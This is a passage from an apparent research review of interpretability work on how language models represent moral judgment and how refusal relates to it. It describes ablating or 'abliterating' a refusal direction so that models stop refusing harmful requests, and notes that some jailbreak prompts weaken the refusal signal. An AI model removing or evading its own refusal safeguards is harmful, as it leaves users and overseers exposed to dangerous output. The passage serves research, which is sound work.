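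The heads therefore respond to more than norms. Losing a raffle breaks no rule, so Sripada and Stich's norm database would contain nothing about it, yet the heads contribute about as much to the verdict on losing a raffle as to a verdict on rudeness. Even in the harvest and strawberry cases, the heads' share was four times that of ten random heads.

Steering gave a similar result. The researchers took the difference in means between the better and worse versions of normative but non-moral pairs. They then added this direction at the last token, three quarters of the way through the model, while it judged pairs not used to compute the direction. In all 14 models, this raised the scores for both versions of moral, normative and descriptive pairs, by 40 to 240% of the normal gap between the two versions.

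This direction changed moral verdicts even though it was built without any moral sentences. A direction built only from moral pairs pointed much the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94 (1 would mean identical directions). So in the steering experiments on moral foundations, a push towards "care" could raise a model's care score by making the model more approving of everything.

The researchers also subtracted the average for the other normative phrases from the average for the moral ones, to get a direction for the subject of a judgment rather than its verdict. Adding this direction made every model more likely to call a matter moral when asked what kind of matter it was, but it lowered verdicts of every kind, with no special effect on moral ones. The models thus represent "this is a moral question" and "this is good" along different directions, so a researcher who builds a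 "morality direction" could get either one, depending on the prompts used in the subtraction.

### What is specific to moral judgment

The models can tell moral questions from other ones. Liga and colleagues gave them five examples that introduced labels such as morality, safety and manners, then had them complete phrases followed by "is a matter of". Of the labels for the five standards, the one each model gave the highest probability matched the human raters' choice in 81 to 92% of cases.

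A model might work this out only when a prompt asks for it. To see whether the information is present during an ordinary verdict, the researchers applied a Jacobian lens to the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. This tool estimates a model's next-word probabilities from the hidden state of an earlier layer by treating the remaining layers as a linear function. When the prompt asked only for a verdict and ended in a plain "is", the probability of words such as "morality" at the best layer still separated moral pairs from other normative ones almost perfectly.

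The lens also gives a direction for the moral words, such as "morality" and "ethics". In seven of the eight models, removing this direction at the last token, or swapping it for another standard's direction, lowered the moral preference by 2 to 11%. The preference on other normative pairs fell by about half as much or not at all, and the preference on descriptive pairs barely changed. Because the direction comes from the moral words, the researchers could not have accidentally fitted it to the pairs they tested.

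This is good evidence that when the models judge a matter, they use the information that it is a moral one. The effect is smaller than the loss from ablating the ten heads, but the two are hard to compare. The researchers removed the heads' contributions at every position in the text but removed the direction at only one token in one layer, so later layers could recover the missing information from earlier tokens.

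The evidence from individual neurons is weaker. The researchers used half of the pairs to select the 25 neurons in each layer that best distinguished moral from other normative pairs. They then ablated those neurons while the model judged the other half. In four Llama models, this lowered the moral preference by 5 to 9% and left the other preferences almost unchanged, but only when the word "morally" was left out. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the moral preference fell by 9% and the other normative preference by 1%.

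Moral pairs also have typical subjects, such as children, strangers and injuries, and the neurons might respond to those. To check, Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of "twins", which share a scenario and differ only in who bears the consequences. In one set, the moral twin describes driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the prudential twin describes not fastening your own. Ablating the neurons weakened the verdicts on both twins about equally. The moral verdict fell further than the prudential one only in the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and the difference was one or two percentage points. Most of the neurons' effect therefore seems to come from what the twins share, such as the danger of driving without a seatbelt, and not from who is in danger.

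The models' answers do sometimes distinguish the twins. Each of the 14 models judged them with and without "morally", and the preference for the better version was larger for the moral twin in 11 of the 28 comparisons and smaller in none. A classifier trained on the hidden states for the main pairs also identified the moral twin 90% of the time without further training. So the models represent the difference between endangering a child and endangering oneself, but the ablated neurons explain little of its effect on their verdicts.

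These results suggest that, for short verdicts, most of what researchers have located in the 14 models is used to judge by every standard, and separate information about which standard applies contributes a little to the moral verdict. A general system of this kind therefore still includes some distinct representation of morality.

### When moral judgment affects grammar and prices

If a model uses the same components to judge different kinds of value, its judgments of one kind might interfere with its judgments of another. Cho and colleagues looked for this interference, which they call value entanglement, in judgments of morality, grammar and price.

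The study started with 17 sentences about acts that ranged from donating a kidney to a stranger to attacking a crowded venue. For the grammar test, each sentence had four versions, ranging from no errors to four or more. For the price test, the four versions each mentioned an irrelevant object from a different price range. In the kidney sentence, the narrator notices the nurse's watch, which is either a cheap Casio, a Seiko, an Omega or a very expensive Patek Philippe. Each test had 68 sentences, and the morality of the act did not predict the sentence's grammar or the object's price.

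People's average ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (r = 0.05), but in Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages.

The model's price ratings were worse. They correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings but only at 0.2 to 0.3 with actual prices, so it rated the watch as more valuable when the person who noticed it was doing something good.

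The model's moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40 on sentences that were equally predictable to the model at every level of grammar. The researchers used these sentences to check whether the model might give low scores to anything unexpected, since wicked acts and grammatical errors are both rare in ordinary text.

### Reversing the morality direction

Cho and colleagues then intervened on the morality direction described earlier, the difference in means between sentences about good and bad acts. Removing it once did not reliably change even the moral ratings, so they used double ablation, which reverses the direction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human moral norms from 0.92 to 0.68.

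The correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings also came closer to people's, by an amount that varied between layers. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B showed similar patterns. Ratings of animals' size, the warmth of American states and the wetness of weather showed no consistent change.

The researchers describe the improvement as the result of removing moral information that had interfered with the other ratings. But they obtained it by reversing the direction, which makes this explanation incomplete. Suppose the model's grammar rating combines its estimate of the grammar, g, with an unwanted contribution from morality, m:

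rating = g + c·m

Suppose also that a fraction f of the moral contribution passes through the direction. The two operations then give:

after removal: g + (1 − f)c·m

after reversal: g + (1 − 2f)c·m

If the whole contribution passed through the direction (f = 1), removing the direction would leave a pure grammar rating. Reversing it would leave g − c·m, which is as distorted as before, except that sentences about wicked acts would get higher grammar scores. If morality and grammar are unrelated across the sentences, reversal would not improve the correlation with people's grammar ratings. If half the contribution passed through the direction (f = 0.5), reversal would cancel the distortion.

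On this simple model, an improvement after reversal means that the direction carries only part of the moral influence and the reversed part offsets the rest. The moral ratings fit this explanation, since they still correlated at 0.68 with human norms after the reversal. If the direction had carried all the moral information, that correlation should have become negative.

### Interference without a single scale

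The interference shows that moral information reaches judgments where it is irrelevant. It is weaker evidence that one mechanism produces all three judgments, because the influence ran mostly one way. Immoral content lowered the grammar ratings, but bad grammar had almost no effect on the moral ratings, which correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at about 0.05 with their grammar ratings. If the model combined everything good or bad about a sentence into one score, bad grammar should have lowered the moral ratings too. However, attacking a crowd may be so much worse than misusing a verb that the grammar hardly affects such a score. Sentences that describe trivial misdeeds and contain severe grammatical errors would test this.

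The hidden states also fit poorly with a single scale. In an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B, sentences that scored closer to "good" on the morality direction also tended to score closer to "expensive" on the price direction (r = 0.37). In a middle layer, the correlation was strongly negative (r = −0.80), which should not happen if both directions measure the same general goodness.

The model might also have learned to give higher numbers to more pleasant sentences. In all three tasks, 10 was the best or most valuable score, so this tendency could raise ratings of morality, grammar and price without any shared judgment of value. The control ratings cannot rule this out, because they were about animals, states and weather and included no good or bad acts. Asking for the number of grammatical errors, so that a higher number means a worse sentence, would help to distinguish this tendency from entangled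 values.

Entanglement is also far from universal. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost none, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. Their price ratings also correlated with real prices at 0.94 or higher. Some open models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, did equally well, but the correlation between price and moral ratings reached 0.89 in OLMo-3.1-32B. Parameter count did not predict how entangled a model was.

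The overlap between the directions was already present in the base versions of the three models that Cho and colleagues compared, so further training to follow instructions does not seem to be the cause. They suggest that the overlap could help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in other ways. If a model represents different kinds of badness close together, training that encourages one could encourage the others. They have not yet tested this.

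Models that distinguish the three kinds of value in their answers may still have shared components. Liga and colleagues looked for general evaluation heads only in models with up to 14 billion parameters, not in the large models that rate grammar and prices accurately. Those large models might have a separate mechanism for each kind of value, or they might use a common one and take better account of which standard they are asked to apply.

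## The case that refusing is separate from judging

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help embezzling money from an employer. A refusal looks like a model acting on a moral judgment, and it is easier to measure than most judgments because the model either helps or doesn't. Refusal therefore seemed a good way to study moral judgment, on the assumption that whatever makes a model refuse to help with embezzlement should also make it judge embezzlement wrong.

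The opposing view is that a model's recognizing that such a request could cause harm, judging the act to be wrong, and declining to help are three separate things. A bank clerk with a list of forbidden transactions can refuse one without having any opinion about it, and a clerk who disapproves of a transaction may carry it out anyway. If language models refuse requests the way the first clerk does, removing refusal should not change their moral judgments.

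### One direction in 13 chat models

The evidence starts with the 2024 experiments of Arditi and colleagues on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's request and the model's answer. From these difference vectors, they chose the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

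Ablating this one direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too. The direction was therefore both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

In one example, the researchers added the direction while Gemma 7B was answering a request to list the health benefits of yoga. The model declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Adding the direction may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, which led it to refuse. Or it may have produced the refusal directly, and the model then wrote the kind of reason that usually comes with one.

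The difference in means cannot settle this, because the two sets of requests differ in two ways at once. Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector a to the hidden state, and that preparing to refuse adds a vector b. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so

(average over harmful requests) − (average over harmless requests) ≈ a + b

Adding or removing the result changes both parts together. Even so, researchers have often assumed that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness.

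### How many refusal directions there are

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of directions, in which any positive combination of a few perpendicular vectors also controls refusal.

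Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Removing one changes what the later layers compute, and this can alter the hidden state's component along the other. They count two directions as independent only if intervening on either leaves the other unchanged through the layers, and they found several refusal directions that meet this standard. A dot product near zero between a refusal direction and a moral direction is therefore not enough to show that refusing and judging are separate.

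Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, studied refusals beyond those of harmful requests. Chat models also decline questions that are incomplete or unanswerable, tasks beyond their abilities, and requests that treat them as human. The researchers built 11 directions from different kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, these directions typically had dot products of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, though some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

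Steering along these directions had surprisingly similar effects. The researchers used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should not, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, steering raised refusals to at least 85% in both groups. The two exceptions both involved the direction for incomplete requests, which produced refusal rates of 65% and 70% in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen. Steering at the chosen strengths made the models refuse nearly everything, which left little room for the directions to differ, but weaker steering produced much the same balance of justified and unjustified refusals.

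The directions did produce different wording. The direction for requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it is not human, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the directions for harmful requests produced moral disapproval. Similarly, the 11 kinds of refusal shared a core of sparse autoencoder features, while many other features were specific to one style or subject.

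Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. With the direction for safety refusals removed, the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds had a much broader effect, which again suggests that they share a common core. Arditi and colleagues could find a single direction because they built and tested it on harmful requests.

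These results weaken the case for treating refusal as a sign of moral judgment. Steering a model with a direction built from unanswerable questions, which involve no wrongdoing, makes it refuse about as often as steering with one built from requests for help with crimes. A refusal produced by steering is therefore not evidence that the model has judged anything to be wrong.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

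To separate judging harm from refusing, researchers need requests on which the model makes mistakes. When the model answers a harmful request, its internal representation of the request should contain the harmfulness part without the refusal part. When it refuses a harmless request, the representation should contain only the refusal part. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of mistake in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

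One study examined hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens. At the end of the request, the states grouped by harmfulness, and harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay closer to other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the states grouped by whether the model refused, and the same requests lay closer to harmless ones that the model answered. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

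Zhao and colleagues then built a harmfulness direction from the first position and compared it with the refusal direction from the second. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, though some of the difference may come from the positions themselves. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate alone could not distinguish the two directions.

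They therefore designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They followed a request with the question of whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes a request seem more harmful should now favor "Certainly", while a direction that merely produces words of refusal should favor "No". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

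| Request | Intervention | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | add harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Make a cake | add refusal direction | No | No |
| Make a bomb | subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | add refusal direction | Certainly | No |

A change of vocabulary does not easily explain the results for the harmfulness direction. The same steering produced refusals in ordinary use and "Certainly" in this test. Steering towards words of refusal would have favored "No" in the test, and steering towards words of agreement would have made refusals rarer in ordinary use. A change in how harmful the request seems explains both results. The effect may not hold in every model, since a later attempt in Llama-3.1-8B failed a control that matched the strength of the steering.

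The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" about the cake to mean that the model's judgment of harm stayed the same. But the refusal direction also produced a "No" about the bomb, and a push towards refusal is unlikely to have made the model consider bombs harmless. More plausibly, the push made the word "No" more probable whatever the model had registered about harm. The test shows that the refusal direction does not make requests seem more harmful, but it cannot show whether the model's judgment of harm stayed the same, because the push itself can explain the "No".

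When Zhao and colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised a related objection, pointing out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional label and that the direction seems to work shallowly, by producing words of refusal whose meaning depends on context. If they are right, the direction has even less to do with moral judgment than its name suggests.

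Two other findings fit this account. Some prompts that trick a model into answering a harmful request weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. On prompts that use persuasion, a classifier based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Training models further to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal almost unchanged. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and proposes a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together.

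These findings concern harm, which is narrower than moral wrongness. A model could detect that a request is dangerous without judging anyone's conduct, and a broken promise can be wrong even if it hurts nobody. To find out whether refusal is separate from moral judgment, researchers also have to measure the model's moral verdicts.

### Moral content first, refusal later

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) makes this comparison, mainly in OLMo-3-7B. Ai2 publishes versions of this model saved at many points during training, so researchers can see when each representation forms.

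The study built three moral directions, each a difference in means between moral and neutral texts. The texts came from short stories about people's conduct, fables and ETHICS. Reblitz-Richardson calls the set of all linear combinations of these directions the moral subspace.

This subspace formed early in pretraining, when the model learns only to predict text. After 1,000 training steps, its cosine similarity with the final pretrained version was already 0.869. Training on example conversations then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, reducing its similarity with the pretrained version to 0.757. The remaining training stages hardly changed it.

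The refusal direction, by contrast, had only a weak precursor in the pretrained model. The difference in means between harmful and harmless requests in that model had a similarity of 0.155 with the refusal direction in the finished chat model. This is above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.070. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 saved versions from late pretraining.

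Comparing 0.155 with 0.757 is fairer than Reblitz-Richardson's comparison with 0.999, because 0.155 and 0.757 both span the training that turns a text predictor into a chat model. The gap is still large, but part of it may arise because the study measured moral content at ordinary words and refusal at a formatting token that has little use in a pretrained model.

Refusing and judging also seem loosely connected in the finished model's behaviour. OLMo-3 complied with borderline requests 77% of the time when its hidden states showed that it had recognised the moral content, and 73% of the time when they did not. If refusal depended mainly on recognising moral content, the model should have complied less often when it recognised that content.

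Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with a judgment direction at the formatting token just before the answer. The judgment direction is the difference between the mean hidden state that precedes approval and the mean that precedes disapproval. The cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. These values are limited evidence that the directions are separate, because hidden states at that token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, and even unrelated directions can have similarities of 0.4 or 0.5 there. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the low values as a failure to detect overlap and uses interventions to find out what refusal depends on.

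### Copying only the moral part

The main experiment is a form of activation patching. It uses pairs of similarly worded requests with opposite moral status, such as planning how to embezzle an employer's funds and planning how to manage them honestly. Instead of copying all the activity from one run into the other, the study copied only the part that lies along k moral directions, then measured how far the hidden state moved along the refusal direction or the judgment direction:

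share(k) = (shift when only k moral directions are copied) / (shift when everything is copied)

In an initial test on 23 pairs, for example, copying everything moved the state by 0.0833 along the refusal direction, and copying only the moral subspace moved it by 0.0282, a share of 34%. The equivalent share for judgment was 52%. The full sweep increased k step by step and pooled 42 pairs of requests for the refusal figures:

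| Moral directions copied | Share of judgment effect | Share of refusal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content reproduced a steadily larger share of the judgment effect, but the share of the refusal effect levelled off at about a quarter. Random directions had almost no effect on either. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the refusal effect, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a perception of harm and does not use most of the moral content that judgment uses.

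The levelling off appeared in the original 23 pairs and again, less clearly, in 19 new ones. The difference between judgment and refusal is less certain. The study gives no margin of error for the gaps in the table, but it does for a related measure, the difference between the shares for the moral subspace as a whole. That difference was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. The interval includes zero, and the study estimates that settling the matter would take about 140 pairs.

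The numbers also don't fully support the conclusion about harm. If the harm direction reproduces a third of the refusal effect, the other two thirds depends on something else, which could include the wording or topic of the requests. The experiment is better evidence of what refusal does not use than of what it does. It also measured movements inside the model, and a movement along the refusal direction may not change the answer.

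The study ran the full causal test only on OLMo-3. Smaller patching experiments on two other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 12, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the refusal effect and 0.79 of the judgment effect, so refusal appeared to use moral content as broadly as judgment did. In Qwen2.5-7B, they reproduced 0.54 of the refusal effect, more than the 0.38 for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether refusal used less moral content than judgment. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, the study reports only correlations, and refusal correlated more with harm than with other moral content.

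The gap between refusal and judgment in OLMo-3 also depends on the layer. The main sweep used layer 16. At layer 12, the layer used for the comparison with Llama, OLMo-3's shares were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a much smaller gap. The two models still differ there, but mostly because of how strongly Llama's refusal responds to moral content.

### Moral verdicts without the refusal direction

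The most direct test resembles a lesion study. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from three models and gave them 48 moral scenarios, each with a forced choice of answers:

| Model | Refusal rate before → after | Moral accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 → 0.000 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 → 0.475 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

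OLMo-3 stopped refusing altogether but got two more scenarios right than before. Qwen also stopped refusing and got three fewer right, which was within the range for random directions, according to the study. In both models, refusal disappeared while moral accuracy barely changed, which is a single dissociation.

Llama got seven fewer scenarios right. Random directions of the same strength left its accuracy at 0.747, give or take 0.007, so the loss of accuracy is specific to the refusal direction. With that direction only half removed, accuracy had already fallen by about 0.08 while the model still refused 90% of harmful requests, so the fall in accuracy cannot be a consequence of the model refusing less.

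The patching results suggest that ablation damages Llama's moral judgment because its refusals draw on broad moral content. If so, the average difference between the requests it refuses and those it answers will contain some of that content, and ablating that direction will remove it. The similarity between two directions is a poor guide to this damage. Llama's refusal and judgment directions were the least similar of the three models', at 0.08, yet removing its refusal direction damaged judgment the most.

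The paper also gives a second pair of accuracies for OLMo-3, 0.73 and 0.75. These come from an earlier run with a different set of harmful and borderline requests, on which removing the direction lowered refusals from 25% to zero. The 0.79 comes from the later comparison of all three models. Accuracy hardly changed in either run, and a difference of one or two scenarios in 48 is too small to show that OLMo-3 got better or worse.

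A third test used another form of ablation, with 100 harmful requests and 120 moral questions. This time, OLMo-3's refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had refused. Its moral accuracy again stayed almost the same, at 0.750 compared with 0.742. The test shows that an intervention can change half of a model's decisions about harmful requests with almost no change in its accuracy on moral questions. It does not show that judgment survives without refusal, because the model still refused most of the requests.

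In the same test, Reblitz-Richardson also tried the reverse intervention, removing the judgment direction. OLMo-3 then refused 12 more requests and answered none that it had previously refused. Removing five random directions instead changed no decisions. This could mean that moral judgment influences refusal, so that the two are not completely separate. But removing the judgment direction did not lower moral accuracy either, which was 0.758 afterwards, so the model may not need that direction to judge. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the direction carries moral judgment into the refusal decision or only lies close to what controls refusal.

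Refusal does not always depend on one removable direction. In GPT-OSS-20B, removing the most effective direction that left the answers coherent reversed only 4% of refusals. Even in OLMo-3, many attention heads contribute to the refusal direction. The ten most important heads account for 45% of the specific effect that the study attributes to heads, and the top 67 account for 80%. None of the top ten responds clearly to moral content or to harm.

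### Changes where there is nothing to refuse

Ablating refusal can also lower a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions. This is evidence against a strong version of the separation thesis, in which refusal can be removed without affecting anything else. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated the difference-in-means refusal direction, scores fell in all seven models they tested, by 3.0 to 8.3 percentage points. Ablating directions they had trained to leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged lowered scores by only 1.8 to 4.4 points, so some of the damage came from other information mixed into the difference in means.

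Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found side effects in a task unrelated to harm. "Abliteration" is a common name for deleting a refusal direction from a model's weights. Fafuła tested a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model, each in its original version and in a version someone else had edited to remove refusal. All four versions predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, with five attempts per stock and week, for 21,600 predictions in total. Both versions of each model received the same analysts' reports and instructions.

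The original models never refused the task, so the editing had no refusals to remove. But the edited Gemma predicted a market rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The edited models were more optimistic both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, and they were no better at forecasting. Fafuła had registered the prediction that they would be more optimistic before collecting the data.

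The edited Qwen followed the required answer format as well as the original did, so general damage is unlikely to explain why its predictions changed. Qwen's stated confidence rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Gemma's fell by 0.008, so the editing did not simply raise the models' stated confidence.

The study shows that models edited to remove refusal can differ from the originals even when there is nothing to refuse, but it can't show that the refusal direction itself controls optimism. Both edited models came from the same outside developer, whose procedure is not fully public, and the study did not compare them with models edited along a random direction. The experiment also covered only one task, in Polish.

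Fafuła notes that the extra optimism could be part of a more general shift towards positive answers. Such a shift could also make a model's moral verdicts milder. The accuracy scores for OLMo-3 and Qwen might not show this, since a model that rates every act a little more favorably may still get the same number of moral questions right.

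## Does an effect follow moral content, or the wording and strength of the test?

The prompt "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". If ablating or steering a component changes the model's answer, that component could be responding to any of these. If the model has components specific to moral content, some of them should respond to the mocking whether or not the prompt says "morally". If the model uses the same components to evaluate every kind of good and bad, they should respond as strongly to a rude remark or a badly cut hedge. An experiment can distinguish these possibilities only if it changes one property at a time and keeps the strength of the intervention constant.

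Liga and colleagues based their main result, that moral verdicts share their attention heads with other verdicts, on 227 pairs. Before writing those pairs, they had searched for moral components with simpler prompts. When they checked that first search, they found that many of its most striking results came from the form of the prompts or from how they had chosen the components.

### Frames, answer words and length

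The first search compared 73 moral pairs with 32 control pairs on topics such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. The moral pairs all ended in "is morally". The controls ended in neutral phrases such as "is typically", and each control pair had its own answer words, such as "warm" and "pleasant" against "cold" and "chilly". For each attention head, the researchers tested whether copying its output changed the answer more on the moral pairs than on the controls.

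In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads (86%) passed this test, even after a correction for the number of heads. So many heads in a small general-purpose model are unlikely to specialise in morality. Averaged over all heads, the effects were 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs, so the test mostly measured a difference between the two sets of prompts that affected nearly every head.

A pilot in the same model replaced the controls with 81 pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Like the moral pairs, these ended in "is morally", and the researchers scored them with the same answer words. The average effect on moral pairs was only 1.03 times the effect on the new controls. The original excess therefore came from the frame (the fixed words around the phrase), the answer words or the subject matter of the first controls, rather than from moral content. The pilot changed these three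 together, so it could not separate their effects.

The strength of the model's preference for one version of a pair does not explain the excess either. That preference averaged 0.25 on both the original controls and the 81 new pairs, but the heads' effects added up to 1.6 on the controls and 3.4 on the new pairs.

The same excess made instruction tuning appear to reduce the number of moral heads in small models. In models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the number of apparently moral heads fell by 32 to 95% after tuning, while larger models showed no such drop. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average excess over all heads had fallen from 2.25 to 0.92, so fewer heads crossed the threshold. When the excess was removed from the measurement, the pattern across heads hardly changed with tuning.

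Differences in prompt length caused another error. In about a third of the 73 moral pairs, the two versions had different numbers of tokens, so copied outputs landed in the wrong positions. The researchers had seen what looked like two kinds of circuit, one in which every earlier layer contributed equally and one in which the layers differed. Across all 665 combinations of model and pair, the second kind appeared if and only if the worse version had more tokens. In each of the 227 later pairs, both versions have the same number of tokens.

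### Raw effects and shares

The shares that Liga and colleagues used in their main experiment remove the excess seen in raw effects, as three heads with invented effects show:

| Head | Moral pair | Control pair | Ratio of effects | Share, moral | Share, control | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 3.75 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
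| C | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 20% | 30% | 0.7 |

All three heads have larger raw effects on the moral pair than on the control, with totals of 1.00 and 0.40. Dividing each head's effect by the total adjusts for this difference in overall strength. Head A accounts for half of the total on both pairs, so by this measure its effect is not specific to moral content. Head B's share is larger on the moral pair, and head C's is smaller.

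In the real data, the head that stood out most in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect 4.64 times as large on moral pairs as on the original controls, but its share of the total effect was only 2.41 times as large. Roughly half of its apparent selectivity for moral pairs came from the generally larger effects on those pairs.

Shares also have a weakness, because they always add up to 100%. If some heads have a smaller share on moral pairs, others must have a larger one. Any two sets of prompts will differ a little in how the effect is spread across heads, and with enough data many of these differences become statistically significant. In the pilot, 210 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger share on moral pairs than on the other normative pairs.

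### Testing components on the prompts that selected them

Suppose a neuroscientist scans people looking at faces and houses, picks the brain areas that respond most to faces, and uses the same scans to measure how strongly those areas prefer faces. The measured preference will be too large, because some areas were picked partly because random noise raised their response to faces in those scans. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against this error, also called double dipping, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*.

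Searching a language model for moral components and selecting the highest-scoring ones can greatly inflate their measured effects. In the first search by Liga and colleagues, the best sparse autoencoder features scored 17.85 and 19.56 on two measures of specificity. An analysis that accounted for the selection gave 1.92 and 1.49.

Testing heads on fresh prompts removes the effect of chance in selecting them, but another bias can remain. If moral pairs often mention children and strangers, heads chosen on some moral pairs may favor other moral pairs because they respond to people rather than to moral content. To address this, the researchers also ran the selection in reverse. In addition to choosing heads on half of the moral pairs, they chose ten heads on half of the normative pairs and measured how far those heads favored the remaining normative pairs over moral ones.

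| Prompt | Chosen on moral pairs: moral share / other share | Chosen on other normative pairs: other share / moral share |
|---|---|---|
| Two example sentences, ending in "is morally" | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Two example sentences, ending in "is" | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| No example sentences, ending in "is morally" | 1.18 | 0.93 |

A researcher who ran only the test in the bottom row could have reported finding moral heads, while the middle row alone could have led them to report heads for non-moral norms. The bottom row shows a real lean towards moral pairs, but it disappears when two sentences about a sunny day and a flat tire precede the same phrase. Without the example sentences, the ten heads from the original search also lean towards moral pairs, with a ratio of 1.12, and about two thirds of that lean remains when "socially" replaces "morally".

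Counting heads can mislead even more than averaging them. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 284 heads had different shares on moral pairs than on other normative pairs, while at most seven heads distinguished any two kinds of norm from the other two. But the direct search for moral heads, described earlier, found no such gap on new pairs.

### Features that respond to the word "morally"

The errors were larger for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Liga and colleagues searched 14 SAEs for features whose activation changed more when a moral phrase was swapped for its counterpart than when a neutral phrase was. They found 37 to 222 in each SAE. Far fewer features distinguished moral pairs from other normative pairs, which suggested that most of the original features represent norms in general.

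But the moral and normative pairs also shared the ending "is morally", while most neutral pairs ended in "is typically". The researchers therefore exchanged the endings and measured the average activation of 91 of these features in Llama-3.2-1B:

| Phrase | Ending | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "is morally" | 0.150 |
| Other normative | "is morally" | 0.108 |
| Neutral | "is morally" | 0.096 |
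| Moral | "is typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | its original ending | 0.001 |

The features mostly respond to the word "morally". Changing the last word of a moral phrase removed about 95% of their activation, while replacing the moral phrase with a neutral one removed only about a third.

The later pairs confirmed this in all 14 SAEs. With "morally" at the end, descriptive phrases, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain", activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Removing the word from moral phrases cut their activation to between 1 and 33% of its earlier level. In the ten SAEs from deeper layers, "ethically" typically produced 79% of the activation that "morally" did, "socially" 50% and "logically" 31%. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" produced only 18%, close to the 16% without any such word. The features therefore depend on the word at the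 position where the researchers measure them.

An SAE can also miss most of what distinguishes a good act from a bad one. Let d be the difference between the hidden states for the two versions of a pair, and d̂ the same difference in the SAE's approximation. The part that the SAE captures is

R² = 1 − |d − d̂|² / |d|²

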